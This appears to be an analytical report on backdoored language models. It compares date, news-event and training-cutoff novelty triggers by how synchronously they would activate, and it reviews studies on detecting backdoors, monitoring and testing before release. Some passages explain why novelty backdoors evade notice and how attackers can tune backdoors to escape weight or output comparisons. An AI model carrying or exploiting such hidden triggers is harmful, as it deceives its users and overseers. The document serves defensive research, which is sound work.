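| B | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 15 February 2026 |
| C | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 15 June 2026 |
| D | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 15 July 2026 |
| E | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 15 September 2026 |
| F | 15 February 2027 | 15 February 2027 | 15 February 2027 |
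| Synchrony (largest share of onsets in one week) | 67% | 67% | 17% |

The date and event triggers both make B, C, D and E eligible on New Year's Day and F eligible on its release. Neither reaches A, which has already left service by New Year's Day. The novelty trigger reaches all six models, with onsets spread over 16 months.

On 1 January, the same four models are eligible at once whichever trigger they learned. In October 2026, five models are eligible with the novelty trigger and none with the calendar-year or news-event trigger.

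A shared date does little to synchronise onsets unless many affected models are already in service when it arrives. The date trigger has high synchrony because many of the six models were in service on that New Year's Day. With the trigger "2026 or later", only A would have its onset on 1 January 2026, because developers had not yet released the others. B to F would each become eligible on release, so synchrony would be 17%, the same as for the novelty trigger. An event in October 2026 would score 83%, because A to E were all in service then.

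### How often the backdoors fire on 1 January

The formula for the firing share needs three more inputs. Suppose that each of the four live models handles a quarter of the group's requests and has learned the backdoor. Suppose also that the date appears in 80% of requests, the Mars landing in 2%, and material newer than the model's training data in a steady 30%.

Date: 4 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.80

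Event: 4 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.02

Novelty: 4 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.30 = 0.30

On 1 January, the share of requests that activate the backdoor therefore rises by 80 percentage points with the date trigger and by 2 points with the event trigger, although the two triggers are equally synchronous. It does not rise with the novelty trigger, because that backdoor was already firing in 30% of requests the day before.

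Ranking the backdoors by total firings would give yet another order. By New Year's Day the novelty backdoor has been firing for fourteen and a half months. If the group handles the same number of requests every month, the date backdoor then needs almost nine months to catch up, even though it fires in 80% of requests.

The novelty trigger caused one jump, when A was released. A was then the only model in the group, so the group's firing share rose from zero to 30%. This is partly an artefact of counting only six models. In a real market, A would join many older models. If these had no backdoor and A took a quarter of all requests, the share would rise by 7.5 percentage points, probably over more than a week because customers do not all switch at once.

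The 30% for novelty is hard to check against real use. The nearest available figure comes from Semrush, which sells search-marketing software. It found that ChatGPT used web search for 34.5% of queries in February 2026, according to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*. The share ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the study's 17 months.

Search use, however, is only a rough measure of how often a model sees new material. According to the trade site Search Engine Land, ChatGPT searches when users ask about recent events, but also when they ask for sources or when the model's confidence is low. Some searches therefore return only old facts. Users can also supply new material without a search, for example by pasting in this morning's email.

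Assuming a steady share of new material is also a simplification. If the share instead rose by one percentage point for each month since a model's training data ended, as in the earlier novelty example, it would be 16% for B on 1 January, 11% for C, 7% for D and 8% for E. The firing share would be 10.5%, and the novelty backdoor would still fire more often than the event backdoor and less often than the date backdoor.

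### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one thing about the example, except the last row, which changes two. Each cell lists the values for the date, event and novelty triggers, in that order.

| Change | Synchrony | Jump on 1 January, in percentage points | Firing share that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 67% / 17% | 80 / 2 / 0 | 80% / 2% / 30% |
| No model receives a date | 0% / 67% / 17% | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0% / 2% / 30% |
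| Two of the four live models never learned the backdoor | 67% / 67% / 17% | 40 / 1 / 0 | 40% / 1% / 15% |
| 40% of requests mention the event | 67% / 67% / 17% | 80 / 40 / 0 | 80% / 40% / 30% |
| The event falls in March 2026 | 67% / 33% / 17% | 80 / 0 / 0 | 80% / 2% / 30% |
| Each release replaces the previous model at once | 17% / 17% / 17% | 80 / 2 / 0 | 80% / 2% / 30% |
| People keep using A, with the date | 83% / 83% / 17% | 80 / 2 / 0 | 80% / 2% / 30% |
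| People keep using A, without the date | 67% / 83% / 17% | 64 / 2 / 0 | 64% / 2% / 30% |

### No date supplied

When the input contains no date, the date trigger drops from first place to last. The event trigger then causes the largest jump, though it is only 2 points, and the novelty trigger has the highest firing share.

A backdoor might instead respond to the year that a model assumes when nobody tells it the date. This version of the date trigger would probably not activate any of the six models, so the first rhymes would come from a later generation. None of the six has training data from 2027, so even F, released six weeks into that year, would probably assume that it was still 2026.

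Errors in the assumed year are more likely to delay the backdoor than to bring it forward. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year implied by 13 pretrained models' use of tense, and it was too early in eight models, right in four and too late in one. A model's stated year can also lag. When they removed every example containing a year from OLMo2-1B's post-training data, the model output 2021 as the current year, two years earlier than with ordinary post-training.

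If C made the opposite error and assumed the year was 2027, it would start rhyming when it was released in June 2026, more than six months before the trigger date.

Companies are more likely to supply the date in some services than to leave it out everywhere. In this example, the date trigger keeps the largest jump if more than 2% of requests contain the date, and the highest firing share if more than 30% do. An app that adds the date to every conversation could easily meet both conditions, even if many other services leave it out.

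### Half the models without the backdoor

If two of the four live models never learned the backdoor, all three firing shares fall by half and the ranking stays the same.

"Half the models" could also mean three of the six. If each set of three is equally likely, the date trigger's jump has a 20% chance of being 20 points, a 60% chance of being 40 and a 20% chance of being 60. The jump varies with how many of the three are A or F, because those two models are not in service on 1 January and cannot add to it.

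The affected models would probably be those with more recent training data, not a random half. Suppose the poisoned text first appeared online in December 2025. Only C, D, E and F could have learned from it, because the training data for A and B had already ended. Three of the four models live on New Year's Day would then have the backdoor, and the date trigger's jump would be 60 points.

Model size might matter less, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned data used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so there is no good reason to assume that the largest models would escape.

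The size of the jump also depends on how heavily the affected models are used. Real usage is far from equal and varies by product. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Opus models handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool, but only 10% of conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Suppose B handles 5% of the group's requests, C 10%, D 35% and E 50%. The date trigger's jump is then 12 points if only B and C have the backdoor, and 68 points if only D and E have it.

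Usage may also be unusual on New Year's Day. The share of personal conversations in chat and Cowork rises from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, and a public holiday might have a similar effect. If people mainly used the backdoored model for work, part of the jump might come only on Monday 4 January, when many of them return to work. That is still within the seven-day measurement window.

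The ranking changes only if models learn one trigger less reliably than another. The date backdoor would fire less often than the novelty backdoor only if models were less than three-eighths as likely to learn it as the novelty backdoor. Its jump would be smaller than the event trigger's only if models were less than a fortieth as likely to learn it as the event trigger. The first gap is plausible, since nobody knows how much harder one trigger is than another for a leading model to learn.

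### An event in 40% of requests

If the event is more widely discussed, the event trigger's jump rises to 40 points. That is half the date trigger's jump, but the event backdoor now fires more often than the novelty backdoor, as it does whenever more than 30% of requests mention the event.

For a general chatbot, even 2% seems high. Three real events give an idea of the scale:

- *US tax deadline.* On 14 April 2026, the day before the deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on the average day in May. Taxes made up 0.14% of conversations in May, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used the same Anthropic data. If both counted conversations in the same way, the peak was about 1.1%.
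- *State primary elections.* Politics makes up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude. Free Systems estimated that holding a primary in May 2026 raised a state's share by about 0.1 percentage points, by comparing eight states that held one with 22 that voted later.
- *US presidential election of 2024.* Elections accounted for less than 0.5% of Claude's overall use that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024).

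These figures count conversations about a subject, so they miss those that mention it only in passing, perhaps in a long document or a search result. The first landing on Mars would also attract more interest than a state primary. Still, ordinary curiosity seems unlikely to put one event into 40% of all requests.

A system prompt that mentioned the landing could activate the news-event trigger, and companies sometimes edit these prompts in response to news. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude's training data had ended in April, so the model could not give the new dates. Anthropic then made the model's cutoff clearer in its system prompt and in a banner for users.

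If the event trigger depended on people's questions, the number of rhymes would rise less abruptly than with the date trigger. Anthropic found that users ask Claude for news most often at 7 a.m. local time, so the number might climb as morning reached each country.

### An event in March 2026

If the imaginary landing happens in March 2026 instead, only A and B are in service, so they become eligible together and C, D, E and F follow on their release dates. Synchrony halves to 33%, and 1 January 2027 has no special significance for the event trigger. The table is based on the generous assumption that 2% of requests still mention the landing nine months later.

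The event trigger now behaves much like the novelty trigger, with most of its onsets spread over the release schedule, but the two still respond to different material. A report of the March landing sets off the event trigger in all six models but the novelty trigger only in A, B and C, because D, E and F have training data from after the landing.

Real models also differ in this way. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built from puzzles that people posted online, set aside 254 puzzles from May and June 2026 to measure how models do on puzzles newer than their training data. These were new to six of the nine models tested, but the other three had stated cutoffs of June 2026.

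### Faster replacement

If each release immediately replaces the previous model, E is the only model in service on New Year's Day. The date and event triggers then have no advantage in synchrony, since all three triggers score 17%. A, B, C and D leave service without becoming eligible for the date or event trigger, but the novelty trigger still reaches all six models in turn.

The jumps do not change, because E now handles all of the group's requests, but the risk is more concentrated. If each model has an independent 50% chance of having learned the backdoor, the expected jump for the date trigger is 40 points with either schedule. The chance of the full 80-point jump is 1 in 16 with four live models and 1 in 2 with E alone, where the only other outcome is no jump.

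Some real models have been replaced within four months of release. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 2 September. By 8 October, eight weeks after the first release, Google was sending requests for the older model to the newer one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was available for less than four months, after which its name pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

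Automatic switching can by itself cause a jump, even for the novelty trigger. Suppose E has the backdoor but D does not, and the developer moves every request from D to E on 15 September 2026. A novelty backdoor would go from firing in none of the requests to 30% of them in one day, while the date backdoor would stay inactive until January. If the switch happened after 1 January 2027, the date trigger would again cause the larger jump, at 80 percentage points.

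Clustered releases can also raise the novelty trigger's synchrony. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.1 until at least 1 September 2027, Opus 5.5 until 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 until 28 September and Haiku 5.5 until 7 October. If each date is exactly a year after the model's release, as it is for Fable 5, then Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out six days apart. A novelty trigger in these four models would then have a synchrony of 50%, although their shared cutoff did not give them a shared onset.

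A company may replace some models quickly and keep others for years. Google still serves its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who have used them before, with no shutdown date. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 a few weeks before the older GPT-4o. The trigger date in this example, 1 January 2027, falls between those two shutdowns, so GPT-4o would be the only one of the two still in service. Versions that customers have fine-tuned follow the same schedule as the models they come from.

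Slower replacement would therefore favour the date and event triggers. If A had stayed in service only seven weeks longer, both triggers would have had a synchrony of 83%.

### Old downloadable models

A's weights might also be downloadable, and people could then keep using it after its official end of service. Suppose it handles as many requests as each of the other four models, a fifth of the total. If the software that runs A supplies the correct date, A becomes eligible on 1 January along with B, C, D and E. Synchrony rises to 83% for both the date and event triggers, and the jumps stay the same.

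If the software supplies no date, or the same old date every time, the event trigger becomes the most synchronized of the three, because a news report can still reach A when the date trigger cannot. The date trigger still produces the largest jump, since the other four models receive the date in 80% of their requests, but that jump shrinks from 80 to 64 points.

A novelty backdoor also has more opportunities to fire in older models. Of the Wikipedia questions used by Ki and colleagues, 30% were new to Llama 3.1 8B and 30% to Qwen3 8B, two downloadable models with data up to December 2023, but 11% were new to Grok 4.3, whose data runs to September 2025. These figures cover only the Wikipedia questions, but a similar difference probably exists in everyday use.

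The novelty backdoor would fire more often than the date backdoor if old copies handled enough of the requests. Assuming old copies never receive the date, the threshold is about 63% of all requests if 30% of the old copies' requests contain new material, and about 53% if 45% do. A group of mostly current commercial models would be well below both thresholds, but a company that runs only old models on its own servers could be above them.

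### Results that do not depend on the invented numbers

In any group of models whose training data is fixed and ends before release, the novelty trigger makes each model eligible on its release date. Its onset is therefore never later than that of the other two triggers, and it always has at least as many eligible models as either of them.

The date and event triggers also have the same onsets if the event happens on the day the date condition begins and every model can receive both the date and reports of the event. The two triggers can then differ only in how often they fire.

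The synchrony ranking in this example depends on models released at different times still being in service together on the trigger date. If developers instead released all six models in the same week of June 2026 and withdrew them in December, the novelty trigger would score 100% and a trigger set for 2027 would score zero.

The sizes of the jumps depend on the invented percentages, but their order depends less on them. If the models learned both triggers equally well, the date trigger causes a larger jump than an event on the same day whenever more requests contain the date than mention the event. Replacing 80% and 2% with 35% and 5% would make the difference much smaller, but the date trigger's jump would still be larger.

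The novelty trigger's 30% assumes that the current date does not count as new material. Training text mentions many future dates, so a date alone does not show that a request is new. But a model could learn to treat any date after its training data as a sign of novelty. If all six models did so, and the current date appeared in 80% of requests throughout, the novelty backdoor would fire at least as often as the date backdoor on 1 January 2027, and would have been firing at that rate since October 2025.

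## How much warning each trigger gives before many models are affected

A trigger that makes models eligible one at a time seems safer than one that makes them all eligible together, because developers can learn from the first failure before the other models are affected. In the six-model example, the novelty trigger's onsets were spread over 16 months. If developers needed three months after model A's first rhyme to fix every model, they could protect the other five, but if they needed a year, they could protect only F. With the date trigger, four models would start rhyming on New Year's Day, and only F, released six weeks later, could benefit from the warning.

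This argument for staggered onsets depends on four premises:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
2. Somebody traces it to a backdoor and works out the trigger.
3. The finding reaches other developers.
4. They have time to act before the trigger reaches their own models.

### Whether anyone would notice

Users would notice rhyming at once, but they might miss a less obvious behaviour, such as writing code with a security flaw. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write flawed database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. In one version, all five samples for 2024 had the flaw and none of the five for 2023 did. The original model, without the backdoor, produced flawed code 53% of the time for either year, so a programmer who received flawed code from the backdoored model would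 probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

Smaller changes are even harder to detect. Suppose 5% of a model's answers normally contain some error, and a backdoor raises this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a team would have to check about 8,100 answers from before the rise and as many from after it.

A date trigger changes the model's behaviour on one day, so a team can easily compare December's answers with January's. A novelty backdoor is already active on the day of release, so there is no earlier period of ordinary use to compare against. The team would have to compare answers about new material with answers about old material, and those differ even without a backdoor because the model knows less about recent events.

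Automatic monitoring could catch some failures that users miss. *SpecGuard* (2026) proposes comparing a model with a second, clean model as it generates each answer, and flagging requests that make it behave unusually. The monitor does not look for a particular kind of trigger, so in principle it could respond to a date or a news report. But the second model must be clean, which may be hard to guarantee if both models were trained on the same web archive.

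### Whether anyone would find the cause

Matsuoka points out that a learned backdoor, a malicious instruction stored in an agent's memory and an instruction hidden in an incoming document can all lead to the same harmful actions. Each takes different evidence to identify and requires a different remedy. Investigators could practise on models that researchers have released with known backdoors, but an unannounced backdoor in a commercial model would probably be harder to identify.

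They would then have to identify the general trigger condition, not just one input that meets it. Suppose model A, with training data up to July 2025, rhymes when a user pastes in an article from September 2025. Its developer sends the article to other companies as a test. Model C has training data up to January 2026, so the article is not new to it, and it answers normally even if it has the same backdoor. C's developer might wrongly conclude that the model is safe. A useful warning would tell each company to test with material newer than its own model's training data.

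A date trigger would probably be easier to identify. If several models began to rhyme on 1 January, engineers would soon suspect the date, and they could check by changing the date in the system prompt. They could test for an event trigger similarly, by removing the report of the event from a request and rerunning the request.

### Whether the warning would arrive in time

A developer that finds a backdoor may prefer to repair it quietly, since publicity could drive customers away. It may also not know whom to warn, because companies disclose little about their training data. Even a public warning might not reach everyone who runs a downloaded copy of an affected model.

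A lasting repair could take months if a developer had to find the poisoned text and retrain the model. Emergency measures are quicker, and the date trigger is the easiest to counter with them. A company could remove the date from its system prompt within hours. That would prevent many activations, but dates in emails and search results could still activate the backdoor. Turning off web search would remove only one source of new material for a novelty trigger. Blocking every request that mentions a Mars landing would suppress a trigger keyed to that event, but it would also block ordinary questions about the news.

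A user might also set off a date or event trigger early by accident, for example by asking a model in 2031 to pretend that it is 2035, or by pasting in a hoax about a Mars landing. If the model rhymed and somebody investigated, developers could have years to prepare. But people might easily dismiss a single odd reply, particularly if they had asked for something unusual.

When a backdoor activates in some models before others, the first failures can serve as a warning, but only if someone notices and explains them. Otherwise, a novelty backdoor has longer to do harm.

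### What testers can find before release

Testing can give warning before a real failure occurs. The table compares the testing effort for each trigger, using the earlier examples of 300 tasks per condition, 40 future years and 500 possible events.

| Trigger | What the tester supplies | Requests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | A stated year | 12,000 | The model may not treat the stated year as current |
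| Novelty | Current material | 300 | The material may not be new to the model |
| Event that has happened | Real reports | 300 per event | The tester may leave out the event |
| Event still to come | Invented reports | 150,000 | The tester may not guess the event |

The novelty test takes by far the fewest resources, but each new model must be tested with articles it hasn't trained on. A successor trained on the old articles would pass even if it had the backdoor. A list of future years remains useful until those years arrive.

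Testers may sometimes find a backdoor keyed to a future event without guessing the exact event. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, at rates of up to 97%. A tester who guessed the wrong Mars mission might likewise get the model to rhyme. Other topic backdoors have responded much less to neighbouring subjects, so testers can't count on this.

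Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave as an agent with other instructions and tools. The tests in the table would have to cover each important way a company uses the model.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Several studies from 2026 look for signs of a backdoor inside a model. This approach could help most when the possible triggers are unlimited.

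Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The team then gives both models 518 groups of ten prompts and ranks the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

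The method can pick out prompts that are close to a trigger but do not activate the backdoor. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter did not meet that condition, but their group still scored about six standard deviations above the norm. Another suspect model responded to a fixed deployment marker. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top for that model, although none produced the hidden reply.

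Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, eight of which had backdoors. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while a random order would have scored at most 0.31. The signal was much weaker for two models the researchers examined for political censorship.

The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a search through ordinary prompts might do worse. The method also cannot find an arbitrary string that resembles nothing else. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, it responded to its trigger less than half the time, but they tried this with only one backdoor. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

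None of the 12 had a trigger based on a calendar year, post-cutoff novelty or a reported event. If the results carried over to an event trigger, prompts about planned Mars missions might stand out years before the landing. A novelty trigger could be harder to find, because the suspect model and the imitation may have different training cutoffs and so differ on recent news even without a backdoor. For a 2035 trigger, the ordinary prompts would have to carry earlier dates, because if they all gave the date as 2035, the imitation would learn the hidden behaviour too and would no longer differ from the suspect.

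*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Its main methods search for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger, so a defender would not have to wait for a date or an event. Each method turns the differences between the two versions into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning had taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

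Researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters, training one of them in two ways. They also made a second version of each that left less trace in ordinary use, for a total of 12 cases. Their best method, which compares the models' weights, ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour in the top ten of about 72,600 in 11 of the 12 cases. But for one backdoor that switched off refusals, a control model trained on the same prompts without the backdoor ranked refusal words just as high, so the method had found a change in how the model refused requests, not evidence of a backdoor.

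Three of the five backdoors responded to unusual strings, one to classical music and one to Elon Musk. None had any of the three time-based triggers, although Petrowitsch and colleagues mention events after a model's cutoff as a possible trigger.

An attacker who expects one kind of comparison can also prepare for it. The table gives the best position of a whale-related word for different versions of one backdoor, where 1 is the top of the list:

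| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Altered to evade output comparisons | 1 | 8,582 |
| Altered to evade weight comparisons, version 1 | 101 | 1 |
| Altered to evade weight comparisons, version 2 | 261 | 1 |

Using both methods would have caught all four versions, but the researchers did not combine the alterations in one model.

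A larger problem for backdoors that come from web text is that the comparison needs a clean copy of the model from before the backdoor existed. If a model learned the backdoor in pretraining, it would already be there before fine-tuning, and comparing the versions from before and after fine-tuning might reveal nothing. Poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments, while 0.00016% of the training data was enough for the largest model in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues.

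The suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested for backdoors had also acquired them after pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which analyses the harmless backdoors in the Gaperon models, warns that backdoors from pretraining may use a model's normal internal mechanisms. If so, methods that look for unusual internal activity could miss them.

Two other studies did include a stated year among their triggers. Kumar looked for a feature of the model's internal activity that separated prompts with the year 2024 from the rest. The best feature flagged 25% of the 2024 prompts with no false alarms. Both figures partly reflect the scoring rule, which always flagged the top 5% of 2,500 prompts. Since that is 125 prompts and 500 contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than 25% of them. Kumar also used the known trigger to choose the feature,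 so the result does not show that a defender could have discovered the year this way.

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, some of which activated when told the year was 2027 but not when told it was 2026. To look for triggers, they tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked each by how often it produced the hidden behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 comparisons, but the researchers had added it to the list themselves. Needing the trigger on the list is less of a problem for calendar years, since a defender can list every plausible one. They do not report a separate result for the year trigger.

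It may be possible to find some triggers without running the model. Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). The method recovered none of 16 when the attacker had prepared for the scan.

### Why one clean model does not clear another

Even a reliable test of one model may be weak evidence about another with a different training cutoff. The models differ in what is new to them, and perhaps only one learned from the poisoned text, either because the text appeared between their cutoffs or because the other's developer filtered it out.

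Finding the backdoor in one model can be a good reason to test the others, but a clean result is a poor reason to skip them. In the earlier example, model A had a 20% probability of having learned the backdoor and model B had a 50% probability. Suppose a perfect test reveals whether A has it. If the models' chances are independent, the result doesn't change B's probability. With the strongest link, in which A has the backdoor only if B does, finding it in A means that B has it too, but a clean result for A lowers B's probability only from 50% to 37.5%.

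### What a shared record could add

Developers and outside testers could make their results easier to compare by keeping a shared record. Each entry would need the exact model version, its stated and effective cutoffs, the test date, the date given to the model and the age of the test material. It should also list the tools available to the model, the behaviours testers looked for and any anomalies, including unexplained ones.

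Such a record would show which tests had become useless, for example because a newer model had trained on the material. It could also connect failures that looked unrelated to each company. The pattern might suggest which kind of trigger was responsible:

| Pattern across several models | Likely trigger |
|---|---|
| They change on the same day, in requests that state the date | Calendar year |
| They change on the same day, only in requests that mention one event | Named event |
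| Each misbehaves from release, on material newer than its own training data | Novelty |

These patterns would suggest a backdoor, but they would need testing. A shared software update could also make several models change on one day, and many models answer questions about recent events badly even without a backdoor.

Pooling results would be especially useful for detecting subtle behaviour. Suppose ten developers each checked 1,000 comparable answers from before a suspected onset and 1,000 from after it. Together they would have enough data to detect the rise from 5% to 6% in the earlier example, which none of them would have alone, provided that the backdoor affected all their models similarly. However, attackers could use a fully public record to find conditions nobody had tested, so developers might share the details only with each other and with trusted outside testers.
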